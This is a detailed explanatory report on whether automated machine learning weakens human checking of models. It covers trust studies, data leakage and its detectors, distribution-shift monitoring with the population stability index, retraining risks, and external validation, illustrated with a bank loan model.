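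Both packets described the same models, so the models' quality cannot explain why willingness to deploy rose so much. The researchers did not test whether the models were sound, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. The column charts could have helped a careful student. For example, a chart showing that nearly every borrower has had zero collections calls might lead someone to ask who gets those calls and when. The diagram is harder to defend because it illustrates how the tool invents and tests features, which is almost no help in finding a fault in a particular loan model. Yet nine out of ten students were ready to deploy after seeing it. They may have treated understanding how the tool works as evidence about the model it produced.

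Suppose the bank's reviewers look at 100 sound models and 100 with a leaking column. They deploy 15% of each kind with a basic display and 80% of each with a fuller one, roughly the proportions in Drozdal and colleagues' study. The reviewers trust the models much more with the fuller display, but they are no better at telling the two kinds apart, and they deploy 80 leaking models instead of 15. A display that helped them check would lead them to deploy more of the sound models and fewer of the leaking ones, and their average trust might stay the same or even fall.

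Higher trust could also reduce later checking, much as participants with more favourable attitudes to AI made fewer corrections in the annotation experiment. But the students refused to deploy anything on the basis of the first packet, which shows that people do not automatically accept what AutoML gives them, at least when they are new to it and have nothing to gain by deploying.

Users can also come to understand an automated search better without a clear increase in trust. In *AutoAIViz*, Weidele, Weisz and colleagues (2020) gave ten data scientists an interactive display of such a search. The participants' ratings of their own understanding rose from 2.4 to 3.6 out of 5. Their trust ratings rose from 2.7 to 3.3, but with so few people that increase could be due to chance.

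That experiment also had participants choose the best model from a leaderboard, which is more informative than having them give a rating. The leaderboard listed each model's accuracy, speed and disparity in results between groups. Four participants kept the top-ranked model. Five gave up a little accuracy for a model that was twice as fast and had about half the disparity. The last chose a model with no disparity that was no more accurate than guessing. Most participants were therefore willing to overrule the ranking when the tool showed them another consideration. A leaderboard would not give the bank's reviewers similar help in spotting the collections column.

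### Experts and novices

Trained data scientists worry about untrained people using AutoML. "People will make horrific mistakes and not realize they've made them," one told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland. A retail manager would let only data scientists use AutoML, and only after they had shown they knew what they were doing. In the 2019 interviews at IBM, one data scientist feared that people without mathematical training would find it easier to be lazy about applying automated models. Another thought the basic skills of coding and understanding data could be lost.

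These fears may be justified, but they come from people with a stake in the matter. One of the IBM data scientists tried AutoML on a problem he had already solved. It beat his model without any real data cleaning, and his team rewrote the model based on the tool's recommendations. He never used AutoML again, and wondered aloud whether this was because it felt like cheating or because he was afraid of putting himself out of a job.

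Studies offer very little direct evidence about novices. Sun and colleagues report that users with less expertise relied more on a platform's built-in features and were less likely to devise their own checks, but add that their sample is not representative enough to permit comparisons. Two of Xin and colleagues' participants had no formal training in machine learning, and neither was careless. One was the program manager who recommended building a second model by hand. The other, the chief technology officer of a small software company, went back to manual work for critical projects, but he had eight years of experience with machine learning and so was not really a novice. Only one of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's 29 interviewees lacked formal training in data science.

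Technical expertise and domain knowledge also help in different ways. An experienced data scientist is more likely to check for leakage, knowing that it exists and how to test for it. A loan officer who has never trained a model may be more likely to recognise the fault, because they may know that collections staff call people only after they miss a payment. Acting on the fault can require technical skill. Some of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees thought that an analyst who saw a bad forecast would not necessarily know what to do next, whereas a data scientist might.

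Experience doesn't guarantee caution either. The product manager who "let go" of so much had seven years of experience with machine learning. Among the students Drozdal and colleagues studied, those who had used AutoML before tended to trust it more, whichever packet they saw, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

People also differ in how much automation they want. Wang and colleagues' survey, which set out the ten stages of a model's life, covered 217 data science workers at a multinational IT company. How much automation these workers wanted depended on their role and the stage of the work, and Wang and colleagues concluded that users' needs don't justify automating the whole process. One of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees said that people with strong technical skills want to customise everything, while those with less training prefer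 more automation. If that is generally true, the people who know least about model faults will hand over the most decisions. But people who want control don't necessarily use it to check their models. The notebook users in the heart disease experiment had complete control, and seven of them still made errors.

### Who took part and what they could report

| Study | Who took part | Method | Authors' employers |
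|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2019) | 20 data scientists, 5 of whom had tried AutoML | Interviews | IBM and a university |
| Drozdal and colleagues | 4 students, then 20 more | Thinking aloud, experiment, card sorting | IBM and a university |
| Weidele and colleagues | 10 data scientists | Usability test | IBM |
| Wang and colleagues (*AutoDS*) | 30 data scientists | Randomised experiment | IBM |
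| Wang and colleagues (ten stages) | 217 data science workers | Online survey | IBM |
| Xin and colleagues | 16 AutoML users | Interviews, 2019–20 | Universities |
| Crisan and Fiore-Gartland | 29 data workers and managers, 8 of them active users | Interviews | Tableau |
| Sun and colleagues | 19 AutoML users | Interviews, 2022 | Universities |

IBM sells an AutoML product and Tableau sells data visualisation software, so many of the researchers worked for companies with an interest in the answers. That interest does not seem to have determined the results. The IBM team reported that people had less confidence in models built with its prototype, and Crisan and Fiore-Gartland reported that visualisation tools did not fully meet their interviewees' needs. Employers may have had more influence on the questions, because a company that wants customers to adopt its software has more reason to study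 trust than to count the faults its customers miss.

Most of the interviewees were skilled, and the researchers recruited many through personal contacts, including nine of the 16 in Xin and colleagues' study and ten of the 19 in Sun and colleagues' study. People who volunteer to spend an hour discussing how they use AutoML are probably more thoughtful about it than the average user, so these interviews may overstate how much checking users do.

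These interview studies also cannot show how common any habit is. Five of the 16 people Xin and colleagues interviewed build comparison models. Even if the 16 had been drawn at random, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 11% to 59% of users. The interviewers also did not ask everyone the same questions, so some of the other 11 may build comparison models without having mentioned it.

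A deeper problem with self-report is that people can describe the checks they made and the faults they found, but they cannot report faults they missed, such as a leaking column. None of the interviewers examined the models their interviewees had built.

The latest interviews with a reported date took place in July 2022, before vendors began moving from fixed search to agents. An agent gives users much more code to read, but also lets them ask why it made a choice. Either difference could change how much people check, so findings about the older tools may not apply to agents.

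None of these eight studies planted faults and compared how often manual modellers and AutoML users caught them. An experiment with about 42 people in each group would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if 60% of manual modellers and 30% of AutoML users would catch a fault. The heart disease experiment had 15 people in each group.

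## Leakage: how automated search finds it and who notices

Without an experiment that plants faults, the next best evidence is how each kind of fault arises and how often people miss it in practice. Leakage has long been documented. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) drew on cases from industry projects and public data-mining competitions. To avoid leakage, the bank's loan model can use only values that the database would hold, in the same form, on the day a customer applies.

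### Why a search keeps a leaking column

Take 10,000 validation loans, of which 1,000 ended in default. Collections staff called 90% of the defaulters, always after the default, and 5% of the other borrowers, who had paid late. A simple automated search called forward selection works as follows:

1. It trains a separate model on each column and scores each model on the validation loans. A common score is AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random reliable borrower, with ties counting as half. Income alone might score 0.65. Knowing only whether a borrower received any collections calls gives 0.925.
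2. It keeps the column with the best score, which is the calls column.
3. It tries adding each remaining column, keeps whichever raises the score most, and repeats until nothing helps.

None of these steps checks when staff recorded a value. The validation and test loans are old, so staff had already filled in the calls column for them. More elaborate searches compare whole models instead of single columns, but a model that uses the calls column still scores better than one that doesn't.

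New applicants have had no calls. Of the 8,650 validation loans without calls, 100 ended in default, so the model predicts an average risk of 1.2% for such borrowers. If new applicants default as often as old ones did, their true risk is 10%. The bank would approve almost everyone and charge too little interest. The model's accuracy might not cause much alarm. A rule that predicts default whenever there have been calls is correct for 94.5% of the validation loans. It would never predict default for a new applicant, but it would still be correct for 90% of them.

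In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of search on synthetic hospital records to predict at admission which patients would die. Three columns held information from later in the stay, such as its length. Forward selection chose all three in each of ten runs, adding the first after about three steps on average. An AutoML procedure with cross-validation also chose leaking columns. The search still chose all three when the researchers switched the score to AUPRC, which depends more on how many of the patients flagged as high-risk die.

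The same researchers found that, in real records of 430,731 hospital admissions, the leaking columns raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07. A team that tracks AUROC might attribute that gain to good modelling and miss the leak.

When a leaking column is already in the table, AutoML will get much the same result as a person who writes the code by hand and feeds every column to a standard algorithm. The difference is whether anybody reads through the columns first.

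### Leaks between rows

A table whose columns are all legitimate can still leak if information passes from the test rows to the training rows, which can happen when code processes the data before splitting it. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 200 rows, 10,000 columns of random numbers and randomly assigned labels. No model can do better than 50% on new rows. But if the code picks the 25 columns most closely related to the labels before splitting the rows, the reported accuracy is 76%. Among so many columns, some match the labels by chance across all 200 rows, including the ones that later become the test set. If the code had split the rows first, chance matches in the training rows would not have carried over to the test rows.

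Most cases are milder. An analyst who fills in missing incomes with the average over all loans lets the test rows influence the training rows, but only slightly. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with real notebooks, leaks often made little or no difference to accuracy.

Leakage can also occur when the same person or loan appears in both the training and test sets. *Predicting Mortgage Default with Machine Learning* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company that reports on each loan every month. A random split could put a loan's March row in the training set and its April row in the test set. The two rows share an original balance and a credit score, so a flexible model can match them and repeat the March answer. Hu and colleagues avoided this by splitting on both the month the loan began and the month of the report, and discarding rows that fell across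 the boundaries. Since each loan has only one starting date, no loan appears in two sets.

They also cut 110 fields to 42 by hand, because staff fill in some of them only after a borrower falls behind. Then they ran AutoGluon, an open-source AutoML tool, which scored an AUROC of 0.830 on the validation set and 0.823 on the test set. People can evidently use AutoML and still be careful about leakage.

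Even so, two of the four most important columns in that model were the months since the loan began and the current unpaid balance. A lender monitoring existing mortgages can legitimately use both, but they are useless to a bank deciding on an application, because every applicant is at month zero and owes the full amount. The close match between the validation and test scores can't reveal this problem, since both sets contain the same columns. Whether a column leaks depends on when somebody will use the model, which a data table does not usually record.

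Time series allow a third kind of leak between rows, which automation can create even when the original table does not contain it. In Niemer, Chen and colleagues' *Can we trust AutoML to go on full autopilot?*, a chief data scientist and four students used H2O.ai's Driverless AI to predict each stock's return over the following 12 months. They had one row per stock per month, so the targets for January and February shared 11 of their 12 months. The tool automatically added earlier values of the target as columns. February's target is easy to predict from January's, but in real use nobody making the February prediction would know January's target for another 11 months.

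The tool's predictions had a 96% correlation with the actual returns. When the team split the data by date, the correlation was still 90%, because the new columns were on both sides of the split. When they turned those columns off and tested on non-overlapping periods, the correlation fell to 4%.

The team became suspicious because, before running the tool, they had calculated how well the previous month's target would do as a forecast. That forecast uses future information, yet its correlation was only 24%, so a legitimate model should not have beaten it by so much. Finding the cause took much longer than noticing the problem, because even the experienced members of the team could not tell at first which columns the tool had created.

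### Optimism from picking the best score

Even without leakage, the best of many validation scores is partly luck, and a short calculation shows how much luck adds. Suppose 50 candidates are each right about 80% of loans in the long run, and each gets a score on the same 1,000 validation loans. If their errors are independent, then

expected best score ≈ 80% + 2.25 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 80% + 2.25 × 1.26 points ≈ 82.8%

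The square root is the standard error of a single score. The 2.25 is the average of the largest of 50 random draws from a standard normal distribution. This multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates, so even 1,000 candidates would raise the expected best score only to about 84.1%. With 50 candidates, increasing the validation data to 10,000 loans lowers the expected best score considerably, to 80.9%.

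Real candidates share many mistakes, so part of the error in their scores is shared. This shared error moves all the scores up or down together and averages out to zero, so it doesn't inflate the expected best score. Only the error that differs between candidates lets one of them get ahead by luck. If the errors have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75 it halves, and the expected best score is 81.4%.

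An untouched test set removes this bias. The winner was lucky on the validation loans, but that luck doesn't carry over to the test loans, so its expected test score is 80%. The actual score will still vary by a point or so, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. This works only if nobody uses the test score to make choices. An analyst who looks at it, changes a setting and reruns the project 20 times has turned the test set into a second validation set, which Yang and colleagues call multi-test leakage.

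This kind of optimism is less harmful than a leaking column because only the score is wrong, and the chosen model is still as good as any of the others. A leaking column damages the model itself, and the test set contains the same leak, so testing doesn't reveal the damage.

### What detectors catch and miss

The simplest leakage detector measures how well each column predicts the outcome by itself and flags any column that does suspiciously well. *bioLeak* (2026), an audit package for R, compares each column's score with a threshold, and also scans columns in combination if the table has enough of them. Several AutoML platforms give similar warnings.

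Such a check would probably flag the calls column with its AUROC of 0.925. But suppose the bank sells most of its bad debts straight away, so its own staff call only 40% of defaulters. The column's AUROC falls to 0.675, about what a legitimate credit score might achieve. No AUROC threshold can then separate the calls column from the credit score, and the search will still use both. One AutoML user whom Xin and colleagues interviewed had noticed this weakness and arranged the data by hand to get around it.

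A filter can also look for suspicious column names. In Bao and colleagues' synthetic hospital task, a list of forbidden names caught the leak in all ten runs. After the researchers gave the columns neutral or misleading names, the list never caught the leak, but forward selection still chose the same columns.

Bao and colleagues' better detector checked where each column came from, using labels that state whether each column's value exists at the time of prediction. It treated a column built from others as available only if all of its sources were, and it rejected any built column that had no stated source. They found that renaming columns did not affect the check and that it made no mistakes on 90 test cases. But the check depends on correct labels. Someone has to know that a patient's length of stay is unknown at admission and label the column accordingly. The check then applies that label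 consistently to every model, which is valuable if a platform builds hundreds of them.

Yang and colleagues built a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it, to trace each dataset through a notebook. It distinguishes operations that treat rows one at a time from those that combine rows, such as taking an average, and warns if a result that includes test rows reaches the training step. It also checks for training rows that reappear in the test set and for test sets that the code uses repeatedly.

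They compared its warnings with hand labels on 94 notebooks. The analyser found 40 of 59 leaks (68%) and gave one false alarm. They also report 92.9% accuracy, but that figure covers three yes-or-no judgements per notebook, most of which should be "no", so an analyser that never gave a warning would have scored 79%.

By design, this analyser does not look for leaking columns or for rows that are related or ordered in time. Detecting those requires understanding what the data mean, because code that trains a model on collections calls looks just like code that trains it on income.

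Two projects have since built the analyser into code editors. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) added suggested fixes, and eight volunteers tried it. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added support for notebooks and fixes written by a language model, and three volunteers tried it. Neither team measured detection accuracy again. AlOmar and colleagues stress that their fixes do not replace human judgement, and give the example of a model that predicts yearly salary from a table that includes monthly salary.

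Language models can also check for leakage. Alturayeif and Hassine (2025), in *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, trained a small model, CodeBERT, on labelled blocks of code. It found 70% of the leaking blocks, and 86% of its warnings were correct. They also prompted a version of OpenAI's GPT with three examples of each kind. It found 52% of the leaks, but only 19% of its warnings were correct, so a reviewer would have to read about five warnings to find one real leak. Newer models are far more capable, so the GPT figures are a poor guide to what a language model could do today. Each model also saw only one block of code at a time, so it could not find leaks that span several blocks or lie in the data. A model that was also given the data dictionary might do much better, as long as the dictionary lists when staff record each value.

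Duplicate searches look for test rows that also appear, exactly or approximately, in the training data. They work well for repeated records but can miss related rows that look different. For example, a borrower's car loan and later home loan have different amounts, terms and dates, and only the customer number links them.

Another approach is to prevent leaks instead of detecting them. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) proposes software that won't run code that leaks test rows into training. It argues that detection cannot keep up when AutoML systems and language models generate code faster than people can review it. The idea gets some support from the record of a weaker safeguard, the "pipelines" in many machine-learning libraries, which apply preprocessing separately to training and test data if people use them correctly. Yang and colleagues found preprocessing leaks in 18%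 of the notebooks that used pipelines, compared with 12% of all notebooks. Pipelines don't necessarily cause leaks, since notebooks that use them probably do more preprocessing, but the result shows that an optional safeguard fails when people apply it to only some of the steps. An AutoML platform that controls every step after the upload leaves less room for that mistake.

### How often people miss leaks in models built by hand

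Any claim that AutoML makes people miss leaks needs a baseline, and people already miss many leaks in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, surveyed reviews of published research and found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their updated list covered 648 papers in 30 fields, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*.

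These totals are not rates, because many of the reviewers chose papers they already suspected or do not say how many they examined. Where reviewers do give the number examined, the affected share ranges from 18 of 122 papers in a review of neuroimaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. The list doesn't record which papers used AutoML, though much of the work probably involved hand-written code. Kapoor and Narayanan think the true total is far higher, and Narayanan admits to several such failures in his own work.

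In their own investigation, they reviewed 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found leakage in four. All four had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, but the complex models did no better once they corrected the errors. Nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, the two researchers write that when a model does badly, scientists assume they made a mistake and adjust it, but when it does well, they tend to believe the result. Some of the civil war models had reported scores well over 90% and were still published.

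Yang and colleagues ran their analyser on a broader sample of ordinary code, 107,603 notebooks from GitHub, and it reported leakage in 29.6% of them. The rate was 33% for course assignments and 21% for notebooks in popular projects, so experience seems to help, but not much. Even tutorials had a rate of 16%. Few of these notebooks would have produced a deployed model, and some warnings may be wrong because the real test data was in another file. But the analyser also misses about a third of the leaks it is designed to detect, and it does not check for leaking columns.

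Leaks are also hard to spot in code, even for people looking for them. One member of the team labelled 100 notebooks by hand. The team corrected seven of the labels after comparing them with the analyser's warnings and consulting a trained data scientist. In a typical notebook with a preprocessing leak, the step that caused the leak was nearly 300 lines from the step that trained the model.

Companies may do better, since they lose money when a model fails. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people at a car manufacturer who work on systems that interpret images from inside and outside the vehicle. Everyone who built models had come across leakage. Most blamed the data split. One had pooled the images from all the vehicles and split them at random, so nearly identical frames from the same drive ended up on both sides of the split.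 Those who had seen leakage in industry said their teams caught it in a feasibility study or pilot, long before deployment. This is encouraging, although the interviews could not cover leaks that nobody found.

The study's abstract emphasises odd performance, rather than specific tools, as the way leaks come to light. In the detailed findings, however, a small group treated results that were "too good to be true" as the warning sign, while a larger group named checks for similar images or for recordings from the same place. These were methods they use or recommend, so their answers do not show which method has found more leaks. Babu and colleagues also report a leak that a simple image comparison would miss, in which two recordings of the same location from opposite directions looked nothing alike. Location data can match such recordings.

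One interviewee became suspicious because a model did unexpectedly well in situations where it had little training data. Like the stock-price team, this person knew roughly what a legitimate result should look like. Someone who uploads a table to an AutoML platform without having modelled the problem before may not know this. They cannot learn it from the leaderboard, because if every model can use the leaking column, nearly all of them score well and none stands out.

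### What standard splitting prevents

The Princeton list gives a rough idea of how much leakage in hand-built models AutoML could prevent. It shows the types of error found in each of its 41 reviews. In 25 of them, these include at least one mechanical error (no test set, or preprocessing or column selection that used the test rows). A platform that splits the data before doing anything else prevents all of these mechanical errors. The other 16 reviews list only problems that depend on what the data represent, such as related rows, time order, columns that give away the outcome, or unrepresentative samples, though a few also include duplicates, which software can partly remove. The list does not include the number of papers with each type of error, so these counts cannot be converted into a percentage of leaks prevented.

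| Leak | What a platform can do by default | What a person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| No test set, or training rows reused in it | Prevent it, by making the split itself | Whether the table already contains copied or artificially generated rows |
| Preprocessing before the split | Prevent it for steps inside the platform | What colleagues did to the table before the upload |
| Same person in both sets | Little, unless the user identifies the column that links the rows | Which rows belong to the same person, household or loan |
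| Future data in a time series | Little with a random split, more if the user asks for a split by date | Which date matters, and when the outcome becomes known |
| Column filled in or changed later | Flag columns that predict suspiciously well | When and how staff recorded each value |

AutoML is probably less prone to the mechanical errors than ordinary manual work is. The errors in the randomised experiment with heart disease data also suggest this.

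The last row of the table is the hardest, because the column may have been legitimate before someone updated it. H2O.ai's *Target leakage* gives the example of a field for whether a patient took antibiotics, which staff often change after they know whether the patient had a sinus infection. The bank might have the same problem with employment status, if a clerk updates it when a borrower loses a job and stops paying. New applicants have an employment status too, so the field wouldn't be empty on the day of the application, but for old loans it would show the borrower's situation after the default.

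Vendors acknowledge that software alone cannot settle such cases. DataRobot's *What is Target Leakage in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a loan table with a "loan_status" column that makes every validation score look excellent. The article recommends asking whether a new applicant's form would include that column, and says that judging such risks usually takes knowledge of the subject.

The most reliable remedy is to record the history of each value. If the bank's database stores the date of every entry and change, a data engineer can rebuild each old application as it looked on the day the customer applied. The collections column is then zero for every borrower, so it can't help the search predict the outcome. If the database keeps only the latest value, as many do, somebody has to ask the staff who filled in the fields when they filled them in. AutoML doesn't make this harder, but a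 user who knows that the platform protects its test set may wrongly assume that asking is unnecessary.

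## Distribution shift: what automatic validation and monitoring miss

Even a table with no leaks describes only past borrowers, and the bank needs a model that works for people who apply next year. A random split can't test this, because the test loans come from the same years as the training loans. If the table covers 2019 to 2023, the score estimates how the model would have done on other borrowers from those years. A larger test set makes that estimate more precise, but it still doesn't show how the model will do on applicants in 2027.

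Splitting the data by date gives a more realistic test than splitting it at random. If a bank trains a model on loans from 2019 to 2022 and tests it on loans from 2023, the score will usually fall if the 2023 borrowers behaved differently. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with 18 engineers who run models in companies. One of them said that in finance "we always split data by time", and warned that too much tuning fits a model to history. A platform that tunes heavily and splits rows at random by default goes against both pieces of advice. Even a split by date covers only changes that have already happened, so the bank also has to monitor the model after deployment.

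### Changes in who applies and in how they repay

Suppose 50% of the bank's applicants have high incomes, 30% middle incomes and 20% low incomes, and these groups default at rates of 4%, 10% and 25%. The overall default rate is 10%, and the model predicts the right rate for each group.

When only the inputs change, the mix of applicants is different but each group defaults at the same rate as before. If the mix becomes 30% high, 30% middle and 40% low, the overall default rate rises to 14.2%. The model also predicts 14.2%, because its predictions for each group are still correct. The bank may want to lend less, but it doesn't need a new model.

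A change in the relation between inputs and outcome is often called concept drift. For example, in lending, the same kinds of people apply, but their repayment rates change. If interest rates rise and every group's default rate doubles, 20% of borrowers default while the model still predicts 10%.

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish both of these from data corruption, in which the records change without any change in the world. For example, a supplier might start sending monthly incomes in a column that used to hold annual ones.

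| What the monitor compares | Change in applicants | Change in how they repay | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs now and at training | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it if the values shift enough |
| Predictions now and at training | Often detects it | Misses it | Often detects it |
| Inputs and fixed rules, such as "no negative incomes" | Rarely detects it | Misses it | Detects it if a rule covers the fault |
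| Predictions and actual outcomes | Detects it if accuracy suffers | Detects it once outcomes arrive | Often detects it once outcomes arrive |

Monitoring predictions can miss shifts in the inputs. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that one input may shift towards higher risk while another shifts towards lower risk, leaving the average prediction unchanged.

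Existing monitors concentrate on the changes that are easiest to measure. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Changes in inputs and predictions were among the properties these sources monitored most often. Only two sources monitored concept drift directly, but many others compared predictions with outcomes, which would eventually reveal it.

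### An index that can stay at zero

Banks commonly check for a change in applicants with the population stability index. It divides an input into bins and compares each bin's old share, e, with its new share, a:

PSI = sum over bins of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

For the change from 50/30/20% to 30/30/40%, the calculation is:

- High incomes: (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30 / 0.50) = 0.102
- Middle incomes: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30 / 0.30) = 0
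- Low incomes: (0.40 − 0.20) × ln(0.40 / 0.20) = 0.139

The total is about 0.24. Analysts conventionally read a value below 0.1 as little change and a value above 0.25 as a major change. This shift therefore falls just below the threshold for a major change, although a fifth of the population has moved from the top bin to the bottom one.

As du Pisanie and colleagues note, such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, but significance tests can flag tiny changes when samples are large. Among 10,000 applicants, a change from 50/30/20% to 49/30/21% is statistically significant at the 5% level, though its index is only 0.0007. Neither method shows whether a shift matters to the bank.

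The result also depends on which old shares the platform uses for comparison. If the change to 30/30/40% happens in ten equal monthly steps and the platform compares each month with the one before, the index never exceeds 0.003. The same thing can happen if the platform retrains every month and uses the newest training data as its baseline.

When only repayment changes, the index is exactly zero. Every bin keeps its share, so a equals e and each term is 0 × ln(1). An index calculated on the model's predictions is also zero, because the model gives the same forecasts to the same mix of people. The bank's defaults could double without changing either index. The indexes would change only if the cause of the defaults also affected a column in the table, as higher interest rates would if the table included monthly repayments.

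The index can also rise when customers' real risk hasn't changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for marketing purposes, every customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier.

### What people do with an alert

Suppose the index for income reaches 0.3. At several of the companies in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, the alert would go to an engineer who is on call, typically for one or two weeks at a time. The engineer has to work out whether the applicants have really changed, a data feed has broken or the change will pass by itself. They need to know this to choose sensibly between leaving the model alone, repairing the data, retraining and going back to an older model.

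Many alerts don't deserve that effort. If a platform monitors 40 independent columns, each with a 5% daily chance of a false alarm, there will be at least one false alarm on 87% of days (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). One engineer in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* said that about 90% of alerts "aren't immediate" and that people typically ignore most of them. Another described an internal tool that shows how often colleagues have ignored each alert. These teams would have to investigate a sample of ignored alerts to estimate how many real faults they missed.

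For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly in banking, financial technology and e-commerce. Participants found shifts easy to detect but hard to interpret. "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down," one said of the metrics. Teams therefore asked business analysts, who knew about marketing campaigns or supply problems that could explain a change. One team paid attention only when several signals changed together, such as missing values in a column along with a change in predictions.

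Tracing a fault to its source could take much longer. In five of the seven sessions, teams had no systematic map of how data flowed through their systems. One team had "a pretty busy two weeks" before it traced a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the system that imported its data. Another took some months to notice that a filter had removed a quarter of its data.

AutoML may make little difference to this kind of investigation, because the faults often start in the systems that supply the model's data. Leest and colleagues did not compare AutoML users with people who had prepared the data by hand.

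### Waiting for outcomes

The surest way to tell whether a shift has harmed the model is to compare its predictions with what borrowers did. In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, a lender has to wait 12 months to count the defaults among new customers, so banks rely on the stability index in the meantime. Suppose our bank makes 500 loans a month when the default rate jumps from 10% to 20%. By the time the first month's loans have a full year of outcomes, the bank has made about 6,000 loans and can expect about 600 more defaults than at the old rate.

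A lender can get an earlier warning by comparing new loans with older loans at the same age. If 3% of this spring's borrowers have missed a payment after three months, compared with 1% of earlier borrowers, something has probably changed. The analyst has to set up this comparison, because a platform that has only the final target column can't check the model's predictions until the final outcomes are recorded.

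Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. One team in the focus groups dealt with a similar problem by making predictions for a share of its traffic without acting on them. The bank could do this by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model would reject. Other teams told Leest and colleagues that regulation or business risk ruled out such experiments.

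### Retraining can repair drift or absorb a fault

Many engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* were not very worried about gradual drift because they handled it by retraining often, in one case every day. Frequent retraining works well for a recommendation system, where data on whether a user clicked arrives within seconds. But if a loan model needs a year of outcomes, even daily retraining can only use data on borrowers who applied at least a year ago.

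Retraining can also teach a model something false. Suppose a fault in the payment system stops it from recording missed payments by customers who applied online. The accuracy monitor raises an alert because the model predicts defaults that never appear in the records. The platform retrains on recent records, and the new model learns that online customers almost always repay. It then beats the old model on held-out loans, because their records contain the same error. Unless somebody has to approve the change, the new model goes into service and the alert stops. The problem appears to be solved, but the bank is now lending to risky customers.

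A temporary event can have a similar effect even when no data is corrupted. A focus group participant described a model that often retrained on data from a temporary disruption and adapted to it. Its performance fell when the pattern disappeared.

According to *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), teams often retrain on a fixed schedule or when a measure of drift crosses a threshold. The paper's own agent uses more information, such as the cost of retraining, but it chooses only between updating the model and waiting, and neither option involves asking someone what has changed.

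Sadeghian and colleagues tested a more cautious policy. It retrains the model only when there are signs of drift, enough outcomes to learn from and a fall in accuracy. If there are signs of drift but one of the other conditions is not met, it alerts a person and keeps the current model. It first tries each new model on part of the traffic, and restores the old one if the new one does badly or the incoming data look corrupted.

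The results on 13 data streams were mixed. The cautious policy retrained before any real drift had begun an eighth to a third as often as a policy that retrained at every detection. But on most of the streams with artificial drift it also had a lower net benefit, measured as correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and reversals. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than that for a single wrong prediction, removing the trial stage improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. On the stream designed to test corrupted data, the policy restored old models but still did worse than policies that kept retraining.

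Sadeghian and colleagues show that automatic safeguards can cost more than they save, especially when retraining is cheap. Their results don't show that human review is a waste of money. In the simulation, an alert had a cost but nobody investigated it, so no data feed got repaired. The scoring also treated all errors as equally bad, whereas a bank loses far more on a default than on turning down a good customer.

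### AutoML models tested on other populations

Researchers can look for this weakness before deployment by testing a model on people from another place, called external validation. Most of the published examples for AutoML come from medicine. In 2019, Livia Faes and colleagues reported that two physicians with no deep-learning experience built models to classify medical images after ten hours of study. According to Health Imaging's *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images*, the models did well overall at telling two classes apart but fell short on external data.

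Some later models built without code have performed better on external data. *Use of Endoscopic Images in the Prediction of Submucosal Invasion* describes one from 2021 that predicted how deeply stomach tumours had grown, with 89.3% accuracy on an external test. *No-Code Platform-Based Deep-Learning Models for Prediction of Colorectal Polyp Histology*, from 2022, reports consistent performance across several external test sets.

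Models built in other ways also lose accuracy when used at a new site. In *NeuroPlast* (2026), a skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna was tested on images from Barcelona. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. Epic's sepsis model, a commercial product used in many US hospitals, also did much worse in an outside test than its developer had reported. So a drop at a second site isn't evidence against AutoML in particular. Stronger evidence would be a finding that AutoML users run such tests less often than other people.

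The available reviews can't settle whether automated model building weakens human scrutiny of deployed models. Castonguay, Hegg-Deloye and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*, reviewed 13 studies of diabetes prediction and found that few included external validation. But only two of the 13 used fully automated systems, and ten relied mainly on manual methods, so the finding reflects diabetes research as much as AutoML.

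Several papers from 2026 describe models that were built without code and evaluated without an outside test. *Code-free automated machine learning for OCT-based classification of vitreoretinal interface diseases* describes an eye-scan model that used Google's default random split. *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* reports strong results on held-out images and stresses that such a model still needs external validation. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* leaves tests at other hospitals to future work. *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* used a public dataset with no patient identifiers, so the researchers could not confirm that each patient's X-rays were all on the same side of the split.

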